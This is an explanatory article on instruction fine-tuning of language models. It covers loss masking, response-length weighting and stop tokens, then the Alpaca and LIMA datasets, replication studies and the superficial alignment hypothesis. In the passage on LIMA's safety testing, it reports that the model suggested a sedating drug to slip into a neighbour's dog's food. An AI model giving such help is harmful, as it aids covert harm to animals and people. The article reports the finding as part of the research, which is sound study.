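# Instruction fine-tuning as an alignment method: how data quantity, data quality and response length shape a language model's behaviour

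## How supervised instruction fine-tuning works

Supervised instruction fine-tuning turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. They then train it further on examples that each pair an instruction with a good response, so that it responds to new instructions in a similar way. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is usually the first stage in turning a base model into an assistant. Datasets for it range from about a thousand examples to more than a million. Researchers still disagree about how many examples a model needs, what makes an example good, and why the length of the responses affects the outcome so strongly.

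### What a base model does with an instruction

Pretraining only prepares a base model to continue text plausibly, so the model treats an instruction as the opening of a document. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model might follow "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with a request for a cake recipe, as if the line were part of a list of such requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) show actual outputs from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. When given a piece of code and asked what one list in it was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the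 fault, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

So the base model can often answer, but does not do so reliably. This is the intuition behind the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment only teaches style and format. A long prompt can also make a base model act as an assistant. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. SFT builds this behaviour into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the prompt is no longer needed.

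Open-ended requests have no answer key, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) compared its models with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on AlpacaEval, a common test of this kind with 805 prompts. It also used MT-Bench, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. Win rates are hard to interpret without knowing which model was the opponent, and if the judge can declare ties, a model can win more comparisons than it loses with a win rate below 50%. LLM judges are cheap, but their choices may differ from people's, and they tend to favour longer responses regardless of quality (length bias). *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024)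 therefore repeated its comparisons with a second judge and collected 425 human preferences as a check.

Hewitt and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, with the same model after SFT on about a thousand examples, using a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons.

### The loss and the mask

During SFT the model works through each example response one token at a time. At every position it receives the instruction and the response so far, and assigns a probability to each token that might follow. The loss is a penalty for giving the token in the example a low probability, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In its usual form, the loss is

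$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is the instruction of example $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in its response. The token at position $t$ of that response is $y_{i,t}$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is all the response tokens before it. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's token. Because of the logarithm, tokens given a low probability add much more to the sum. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69, and one given 1% adds 4.6.

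The sums include only response tokens. The model conditions on the instruction but is not penalised for failing to predict it, a practice called masking. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) expresses this by multiplying each token's loss by 1 if the token is the assistant's and by 0 otherwise. This extends the loss to conversations of several turns, where every assistant turn counts and the user's turns serve as context. The usual reason for masking, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that an assistant needs to write responses, not predict questions. Training on the prompts would waste part of the learning signal and might lead the model to memorise them.

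The evidence for masking instructions during training is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, trained Llama-2-7B on the instructions as well as the responses. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 4.4% to 9.8% with a dataset of 13,533 examples that had long instructions and short answers, but left it at 33% with LIMA, a set of 1,030 examples with long responses. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overfitting, since a model trained only on a few short answers soon memorises them.

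Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, using five base models and three datasets, and varied the loss weights on instruction tokens and response tokens from 0 to 1. The conventional setting, which masks the instruction tokens, never had the highest average score in any of the 15 model-dataset pairings. The best setting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. This figure probably overstates the benefit of changing the weights, because the best of 35 settings was chosen on the same benchmarks that supply the score, which would produce some gain by chance alone. In three pairings, the gain was below 1%. Masking seems to work adequately, but nobody has shown that it is optimal.

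### Weighting long and short responses

The fraction in front of the loss divides by the total number of response tokens, so every token counts equally and longer responses carry more weight. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) still gives this as the standard loss. If a batch holds one response of 20 tokens and another of 600, the long response supplies 600 of the 620 tokens and so carries 97% of the weight. If the developer instead averages the loss within each example first, and then across examples, each response carries half the weight, and each token of the short response counts thirty times as much as a token of the long one.

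*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, covers both choices with one formula. It averages the loss within each example, then weights the example in proportion to $n_i^{\alpha}$, where $n_i$ is again its number of response tokens. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the token average, and setting it to 0 weights all examples equally. The model's developers use 1 for shorter texts and ½ for texts of up to 256,000 tokens, so that very long samples do not dominate.

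| Weighting | Share of the 20-token response | Share of the 600-token response | Weight of one short-response token relative to one long-response token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens (α = 1) | 3% | 97% | 1 |
| Square root (α = ½) | 15% | 85% | 5.5 |
| Average within each example first (α = 0) | 50% | 50% | 30 |

Whether the loss is averaged over tokens or gives each conversation equal weight can matter in practice. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, describes a single stage of SFT that left the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The developers then split the training into two stages. The first kept the token average and taught the model to reason at length. The second gave each conversation equal weight, and it restored performance on the short-output tasks without losing the reasoning. The second stage also used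 longer inputs and smaller batches, so the new weighting may not fully explain the improvement.

Published formulas do not always make the weighting by response length obvious. Hewitt and colleagues, for instance, write their loss as an average over examples. But each example contributes the log-probability of its whole response, which is a sum over tokens, so a response still counts in proportion to its length.

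The number of examples alone is a poor measure of a dataset's size, because the standard loss is computed over response tokens. A thousand examples with 600-token responses contain as many response tokens as 30,000 examples with 20-token responses.

### Learning when to stop

A base model isn't specifically trained to stop after answering. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, found that GPT-3 usually responded to instructions with irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop at a suitable point. SFT teaches the model to stop by ending each training response with a special token. Developers put each example into a fixed template: a marker for the user's turn, the instruction, a marker for the assistant's turn, the response, and the end token. The loss covers the end token as part of the response, so the model learns to generate it. When it later does so, the software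 stops generation and returns the text. Some early systems used ordinary text instead of a special token. For example, the assistant of Askell and colleagues ended its turn by writing the label that introduced the human's next turn.

A 600-token response therefore gives the model 599 examples of continuing and one of stopping. The model's chance of stopping at each token determines how long its responses run. If that chance were a constant 1%, responses would average 100 tokens (1 divided by 0.01), half would end within 69 tokens, and about one in twenty would run past 300. This is a simplification, because a real model's chance of stopping depends on what it has written. It is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher once the answer is complete.

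The same toy model shows how the weighting could affect response length. It fits one constant stopping probability to the same 20-token and 600-token responses, counting the end token in each. Under the token average, two of the 620 tokens are end tokens, so the stopping probability is 0.32% and the mean length is 310 tokens. With equal weight per example, the probability is the average of 1/20 and 1/600, or 2.6%, and the mean length falls to 39 tokens. Real models can use the instruction to predict whether the response should be short or long, so the effect on them should be much smaller, but equal weighting would still favour shorter responses.

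Hewitt and colleagues tested directly how much stopping contributes to making a model look like a competent assistant. Without fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, they adjusted its output probabilities with three hand-written rules. One made the end token steadily more likely as the response grew, another penalised repetition, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 individual tokens. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons against its fine-tuned version, up from 2.4% with none. Removing the end-token rule reduced this to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others.

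### From task collections to Alpaca

The early datasets came from academic benchmarks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and reading comprehension, sorted them into 12 clusters by type, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model and tested it only on types of task held out of its training. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. Training on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions, did substantially worse. For models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, training with instructions lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks.

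Most people, however, want an assistant for things other than benchmark tasks. Ouyang and colleagues classed about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. They hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model was trained to predict those rankings. The team then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts to train the fine-tuned model to give responses with a high predicted reward. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a helpful prompt in 71%. A version of GPT-3 that the team fine-tuned on the FLAN data won only about 30% of comparisons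 with the model trained by SFT alone. The stage after SFT is called preference training, and using the two in this order became a common recipe.

Human-written responses are expensive, so Wang and colleagues developed Self-Instruct, a method that uses a model to generate most of the data. It starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates. At each step, GPT-3 is shown eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two generated, and writes new ones. GPT-3 also writes the inputs and outputs, and a filter discards instructions that overlap too much with those already in the pool. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-output pairs. Training GPT-3 on this data raised its ROUGE-L score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, so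 part of the gain may come simply from the model learning to keep to the point and stop. The responses in the dataset were very short, averaging 19 words.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) simplified the procedure and had text-davinci-003, which already followed instructions, generate 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then used the examples to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA 7B in three hours for less than $100. Training one model on another's responses is a form of distillation. In a blind comparison, five of the students on the team preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The test was small and the judges had helped make the model. The team also reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which the team attributed to the short outputs of text-davinci-003.

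### What imitation leaves out

In this literature, "alignment" has a fairly modest meaning. Askell and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Such a model does the task, gives accurate information without overstating what it knows, avoids offence and refuses to help with dangerous acts. Their definition of helpfulness includes answering as concisely as possible. The three aims can conflict, most clearly when a user wants help with something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the same definition but prioritised helpfulness in training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluations. They also stress that their standard was the judgment of their contractors, not human values at large. The contractors followed the researchers' instructions and agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

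SFT conveys such a standard only through specimens of good behaviour. Its loss depends on the probability of the example's token and on nothing else. Raising that probability does lower the total for all other tokens, but the loss is indifferent to how the remainder divides between a harmless synonym and a dangerous error. Preference training uses a different signal. For an instruction $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the InstructGPT reward model minimises

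$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

where $r$ is the score that the reward model assigns and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The bad response appears in the formula, and the model learns from the contrast. Askell and colleagues describe this as learning "not just what to do but also what not to do". In their experiments such comparisons beat imitation clearly when responses could be ranked along a scale of quality, as with summaries. On yes-or-no matters, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, they saw little difference.

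Imitation also leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes, because in training it predicts each token from the example's preceding text, even if it predicted earlier tokens badly, while in use it continues from its own output, including any errors. In the position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained with standard SFT therefore never learns to recover from a wrong step, and they survey methods that give some tokens more weight and others a negative weight. "Never" is too strong for datasets whose responses include mistakes and their corrections, but the claim seems right for datasets of polished answers.

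A low loss doesn't prove that a model is a good assistant either. Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 epochs, or full passes over the data. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first epoch, but people's ratings of the responses kept improving with further training.

Finally, the loss trains the model to reproduce every response in the dataset, whether or not it is a good one. One of the Self-Instruct team checked 200 of the generated examples and found that only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable, but the model had been trained on the faulty outputs in the same way as the rest. The team then had a stronger model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the outputs without changing the instructions or inputs. GPT-3 did 10% better in human evaluation when trained on the rewritten set than when trained on the original.

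## LIMA: fine-tuning on 1,000 curated examples

If SFT trains a model to reproduce every response it sees, a few carefully chosen responses might work better than many careless ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this idea to an extreme in *LIMA*, fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples without any preference training. They then compared it with the leading assistants of April 2023. LIMA stands for "less is more for alignment" and refers to both the dataset and the model. Zhou and colleagues took their results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which they proposed in the same paper. Other researchers have since tested the hypothesis more directly.

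### Where the examples came from

Zhou and colleagues wanted the prompts to vary but the responses to keep the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They collected 750 examples from community websites and prepared the other 250 by hand.

The largest source was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers drew 200 examples from its 75 sites on science and technology and 200 from 99 sites on subjects such as cooking and travel. They adjusted the sampling so that the biggest sites would not dominate. Within each site, they took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. An automatic filter then discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers written in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. It also removed links and images but kept lists and code.

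The researchers took 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, using each title as the prompt and the body as the response. Popular answers on Reddit are often jokes, so they hand-picked 150 stories and poems from a creative writing forum there. Another 50 examples came from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of academic language tasks, with one example each from tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing. The researchers wrote the last 200 prompts and answers themselves. Many of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it, a format that had improved the model in preliminary experiments.

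| Source | Examples | Mean response length (tokens) | Total response tokens | Share of response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 104,600 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | 106,000 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 362,200 | 53% |
| Reddit creative writing | 150 | 274 | 41,100 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 4,600 | 1% |
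| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 66,800 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 685 | 685,300 | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues published the counts and mean lengths, and multiplying them gives the last two columns. wikiHow supplies a fifth of the examples but about 53% of the response tokens. If every response token counts equally, as in the standard loss, how-to articles had more than half the weight in training, while the researchers' own answers, also a fifth of the examples, had about a tenth. wikiHow's true share may be slightly lower, because the researchers cut texts off at 2,048 tokens and the published means may describe the uncut articles. Either way, LIMA is small only in its number of examples, and most of its text is in a single format.

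### Training and the comparison with other assistants

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 epochs in batches of 32 examples. They saved versions along the way and chose one from between the fifth and tenth epochs instead of using the final one. They made the choice by reading the versions' answers to 50 prompts held out for this purpose. The chosen model had seen each example five to ten times, over roughly 160 to 310 parameter updates.

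The main evaluation used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by members of the LIMA team. Each model gave one response to each prompt. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another model's and judged whether either was "significantly better". The other models were GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard, text-davinci-003 (which the paper calls DaVinci003), and a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca that the team had trained on the original 52,000 examples.

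| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA better or neither | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 24% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 67% |

The paper's best-known result is that LIMA's response was equal or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. This figure counts every tie in LIMA's favour, including cases where the worker had only a slight preference. When workers preferred one response, they chose GPT-4's about three times as often as LIMA's. The corresponding 65% against DaVinci003 also looks stronger than it is. If each prompt is one comparison, LIMA won about 132 and lost about 105, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

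LIMA clearly beat Alpaca 65B, and this comparison is the best evidence of the training data's effect because it is the only one in which both models started from the same base. But besides differing in size and in how carefully they were curated, the two datasets had different kinds of responses. LIMA's were long and came mainly from people, while Alpaca's were short and came from a model. The evaluation did not correct for response length. Zhao and colleagues later separated these factors by training on the longest responses in Alpaca.

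To check the workers' reliability, the researchers had several people judge the same 50 comparisons. They gave each pair of judges one point for the same verdict, half a point if exactly one of them called a tie, and nothing otherwise. Crowd workers scored 82% with one another, and the researchers scored 78% among themselves. Two judges picking among the three possible verdicts at random would score 56%. GPT-4, given the same instructions, scored 78% with the crowd workers, but its verdicts were more extreme than theirs. It rated LIMA equal or better in 77% of comparisons with DaVinci003, but in only 34% of comparisons with its own responses.

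The team also rated 50 of LIMA's responses on their own, without comparing them to another model's. They judged 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. The training data included examples with a related format for 43 of these prompts, so the team added 13 unusual prompts to the other 7 to test LIMA on unfamiliar formats. Of the 20 responses, 9 were excellent and 4 failed. This hints that the model could generalise beyond the formats it had seen, but with so few responses the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to over 40%. The test prompts may also have been easier for LIMA than prompts written by outsiders. Two groups within the team wrote the training and test prompts separately, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had significant contact beforehand and came to share some assumptions.

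### Small additions: dialogues, formats and refusals

All 1,000 examples consist of one prompt and one response, yet the model could hold a conversation to some extent. In ten live conversations it referred back to earlier turns, but in six of them it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote 10 dialogues and adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comment threads. They retrained the base model on the combined 1,030 examples, a set that later studies often use. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46. The improvement is large enough to be convincing, although the researchers rated their own model and used only ten conversations.

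A handful of examples also improved LIMA's ability to follow formatting instructions. An early version, trained on 994 examples, often ignored requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points. Zhou and colleagues added six examples with formatting requirements, including a product page with set headings. The new model could then write a marketing plan under five specified headings, though no training example contained a marketing plan. They tested this ability on only a few prompts and gave no success rate.

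The dialogue and formatting results both fit the superficial alignment hypothesis. Thirty example conversations could hardly teach a model what a conversation is, but they may be enough to make it consistently follow the behaviour they demonstrate.

Safety training was just as small in scale and worked less well. Thirteen training prompts were harmful or offensive to some degree, and their responses declined all or part of the request and explained why. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80%). It was safe on only six of the ten with malicious intent, compared with 18 of the other 20. It refused an open request for a celebrity's address. But when a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food without leaving signs, the model suggested a sedating drug and gave advice on using it. Zhou and colleagues observed that unsafe responses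 were more likely when the bad intent was implicit. They did not test whether the model also refused harmless requests. Other researchers have since measured the effect of larger safety sets.

### Three ablations and what else they changed

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on at least 2,000 examples, because 1,000 had given less stable results at this size. The model wrote five responses to each of the 300 test prompts, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

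| Factor under test | Training sets | Mean grade | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of responses | 2,000 filtered or 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples | 3.83 or 3.33 | Response length, tone and formatting |
| Diversity of prompts | 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange or 2,000 wikiHow examples | 3.83 or 3.49 | Source, format, and a more than threefold difference in response length |
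| Quantity | 2,000 to 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples | No improvement | Number of training updates |

The half-point gain from filtering is the paper's main evidence that data quality matters. But most of the rules in the filter described above had nothing to do with whether an answer was correct. One rule removed every answer under 1,200 characters, or very roughly 300 tokens, so the model trained on filtered data probably learned to write longer answers.

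Under the grading instructions, more detailed answers would have scored higher. A 3 was for a clear and complete answer that might "lack detail or explanation", a 4 required a detailed answer with additional information, and a 6 required devices such as headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A short answer that fully met the user's need could therefore score no more than 3. The two models' averages, 3.33 and 3.83, lie between 3 and 4, where extra detail makes the difference, so part of the gain is probably due to length. It is impossible to tell how much of the gain this explains, because the paper does not give the lengths of the unfiltered answers or of either model's output. A fairer test would have compared filtered and unfiltered answers of equal length.

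In the diversity test, wikiHow represented uniform prompts, since all of them ask how to do something, and Stack Exchange represented varied ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. An obvious difference is that wikiHow responses in the LIMA set are about 3.4 times as long as those from Stack Exchange. A simple preference for length can't explain the result, because the longer wikiHow data led to the lower grade. But the articles' length and format could still have lowered that grade, even if varied prompts had no benefit of their own, because a model fine-tuned only on long tutorials may write one when the user wants an opinion or a poem. The result is also awkward for LIMA's design, because wikiHow, which did worse on its own, supplies more than half of the set's response tokens.

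The quantity test shows only that more data of the same kind did not make a 7B model more helpful, as rated by one LLM judge, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. The number of examples increased sixteenfold, but they all came from Stack Exchange and had passed the same filter. The sampling method also favoured the highest-scoring questions, so larger samples may have had to include weaker ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that returns depend on the diversity of prompts, but they never increased quantity and diversity together. They also did not repeat the test on a 65B model or measure skills such as mathematics, where additional examples might teach something new.

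### Why held-out perplexity rose as the responses improved

During LIMA's training, ChatGPT's grade for the model's responses rose from about 3.9 to 4.2, even as the model became worse at predicting held-out text. The common measure of this is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rose from roughly 6 to 10 on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples. The researchers saw similar trends at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and Ouyang and colleagues had noticed the same conflict with InstructGPT. Developers usually stop training when perplexity on held-out text starts to rise, but because of this conflict the LIMA team chose their model by reading its answers.

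The conflict arises because perplexity measures how well a model predicts one particular text, while a user needs only one good response out of many. For example, two words might suit a sentence equally well, and human writers might choose each half the time. One model gives each word a probability of 45% and spreads the remaining 10% over unsuitable words. A second model gives 95% to one suitable word, 1% to the other and 4% to unsuitable words. The first model has a perplexity of 2.2 and the second 10.3, because the logarithm in perplexity heavily penalises giving only 1% to a word that writers choose half the time. Yet the second model produces a suitable word 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the first.

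In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed this sharpening directly. They trained models for 20 epochs on 2,000 short passages, until the training loss was close to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the most likely token on held-out text rose from 48% to 74%, and perplexity rose from 13 to 103. They then had the model continue passages by always choosing its most likely token. People judged 43% of the longer continuations at least as good as the human original, up from 26% before training. Fewer than 2% of the model's texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training data, so it was not just copying.

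Sharpening explains the bad perplexity better than it explains the good text. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) made a 1.1-billion-parameter model as confident as a repeatedly trained one by rescaling its probabilities without changing their order. Its text remained as repetitive as before, with only 40% of tokens distinct, compared with 68% after repeated training. The trained model also ranked a different token first from the original model in 43% of cases. Training on a small set for many epochs had therefore changed which tokens the model ranked highest, as well as its confidence in them. These experiments tested the continuation of ordinary text, whereas LIMA answered instructions and its software already penalised repetition, so the same mechanism is plausible but not established there.

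Repetition also complicates the claim about quantity. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared training a 7B model for 128 epochs on 400 long reasoning examples with training it for one epoch on 51,200, using the same number of updates. The model trained on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on hard mathematics and science questions. A small dataset may do well partly because developers can repeat it more times within the same number of updates. The LIMA quantity test could not detect this effect because it fixed the number of epochs.

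### Later attempts to reproduce the result

The most direct follow-up, *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023), came within months. It fine-tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA and on the much larger Instruct collections, which have 56,000 to 59,000 examples with mostly short answers. It then tested the models on 34 benchmarks with fixed answers, covering areas such as factual knowledge and reading comprehension, and used GPT-4 to judge their responses to the 300 LIMA test prompts.

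On the benchmarks, the models trained on LIMA scored higher than the base models but lower than those trained on Instruct. With GPT-4 as the judge, however, the LIMA version of MPT-30B won 60.7% of comparisons with the version trained on all of Instruct, and the 7B version won 54.7%. GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models on prompts from one of the Instruct test sets, so the similarity between LIMA's training and test prompts does not fully explain the result.

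Jha and colleagues also trained on random samples of Instruct. On the benchmarks, 1,000 examples matched the full 56,200 for MPT-30B, and 5,000 were enough for MPT-7B. This supports the claim that small datasets can suffice, but it weakens the case for careful curation, since the samples were random. Benchmark performance depended on the training tasks resembling the test tasks.

The model trained on both LIMA and the random sample did nearly as well on the benchmarks as the model trained on the full Instruct set. At 7B, it also won 65.1% of comparisons with the model trained on LIMA alone, which suggests that 1,000 examples were too few at that size. At 30B, it won 46.7%.

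Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA models wrote longer answers, often in bullet points. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply have preferred longer answers, but they did not measure length. They also trained each model only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

Later studies tested curation better by comparing LIMA with other data of the same size. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters. With 1,000 examples from each dataset, LIMA gave no substantial advantage over random samples of Alpaca or of UltraChat, another general dataset. Training three of the base models on 20,000 examples per dataset did not consistently make them more accurate than training on 1,000. A better predictor of success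 was low perplexity on the training text, which means that the base model already predicted the text well. Most of the tests had fixed answers, so an advantage in the style of open-ended responses would have had little effect on the results.

*Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) compared a version of LIMA in five European languages with a machine-generated dataset cut to the same size. With GPT-4 as the judge, the machine-generated data produced the better 7B model, and the full version of that dataset did better still. On Mixtral-8x7B, a larger and stronger base model, both small datasets did well. The researchers concluded that a stronger base model needs fewer examples, which would help explain why LIMA worked at 65 billion parameters. But each model was scored only once, and some of LIMA's material, such as jokes and poems, does not translate well.

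### How the claim stands in 2026

The idea has become standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls it "the LIMA Principle" and says that 1,000 curated examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. It adds that every response must be factually accurate and that a dataset should mix short and long responses. Both recommendations are sensible, but the LIMA experiments tested neither. LIMA's Stack Exchange filter relied on votes instead of checking facts, and it deliberately removed short answers. Shen and colleagues also treat the success of small, curated datasets as a recurring finding, which they take as a sign that much of a typical instruction dataset adds little or does harm.

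Support has also come from research on reasoning, which LIMA did not cover. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to draw out a model's reasoning ability, and concludes that the structure and quality of the examples matter more than their number.

Developers who want a complete assistant still use far more data. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter supports small datasets only for narrow goals such as a good chat style, not for harder skills like mathematics and code. For most tasks it recommends large synthetic datasets, and it suggests about a million prompts to prepare a model for later stages of training, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that. *EvoLM* (2025) found a similar pattern in 1-billion-parameter models. As the number of SFT examples rose from 50,000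 to 400,000, scores on tasks like those in the training data rose at every step, but scores on unfamiliar tasks did not reliably improve and sometimes fell.

Zhou and colleagues were more cautious than many who cite them. They wrote that LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response. They also warned that writing curated examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale.

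## The superficial alignment hypothesis: does fine-tuning teach only style?

In the LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues define the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in conversations with people. A base model can continue a text as a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a helpful reply, and on this view alignment only trains it to give the helpful reply. Zhou and colleagues infer that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

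LIMA's success fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a few examples might also be enough to teach a new skill if the skill is easy to learn. The wording is also open to dispute, since Zhou and colleagues do not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", and "almost entirely" allows exceptions of unknown size.

### Little data, few parameters or only a prompt

Researchers have defended the hypothesis with three kinds of evidence. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) treats these as three readings of the hypothesis. One, the data reading, is that a few fine-tuning examples are enough, as with LIMA.

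The parameter reading is that only a few of the model's parameters need to change. A common method called LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices, usually with less than 1% as many parameters as the model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, on top of a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion. The model then solved 91% of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. They used reinforcement learning. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the result, but that is still at most about 13,000 parameters, or fewer than two for every million in the model.

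The prompt reading goes furthest: no parameter needs to change, because the right prompt makes a base model behave like an assistant.

Evidence for one reading of the hypothesis does not automatically support another. For example, fine-tuning on a small dataset can change every parameter, and finding the right values for just 13 parameters may take a lot of data. A prompt can supply facts as well as style.

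### Token predictions before and after alignment

The best-known evidence for the prompt reading comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which first measured how much alignment changes a model's predictions. Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had tuned with SFT and preference training, answered 1,000 instructions by always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same instruction and the response so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's chosen token.

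The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call tokens at the other 7.8% of positions "shifted". Two other pairs of 7B models, whose assistants were tuned by SFT alone, had similarly few shifted tokens. These were mostly words that structure a reply or signal caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", while the words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. The differences between the base and tuned models also shrank as the response went on.

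These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was given the chat model's text at every step. Generating on its own, it would soon produce different text. If the models' first choices matched 77.7% of the time at each position, independently of other positions, they would write the same first ten tokens in only 8% of responses. The true figure is probably lower, since the disagreements cluster at the start. The measurement does show that the base model can continue a good answer once it is given the beginning.

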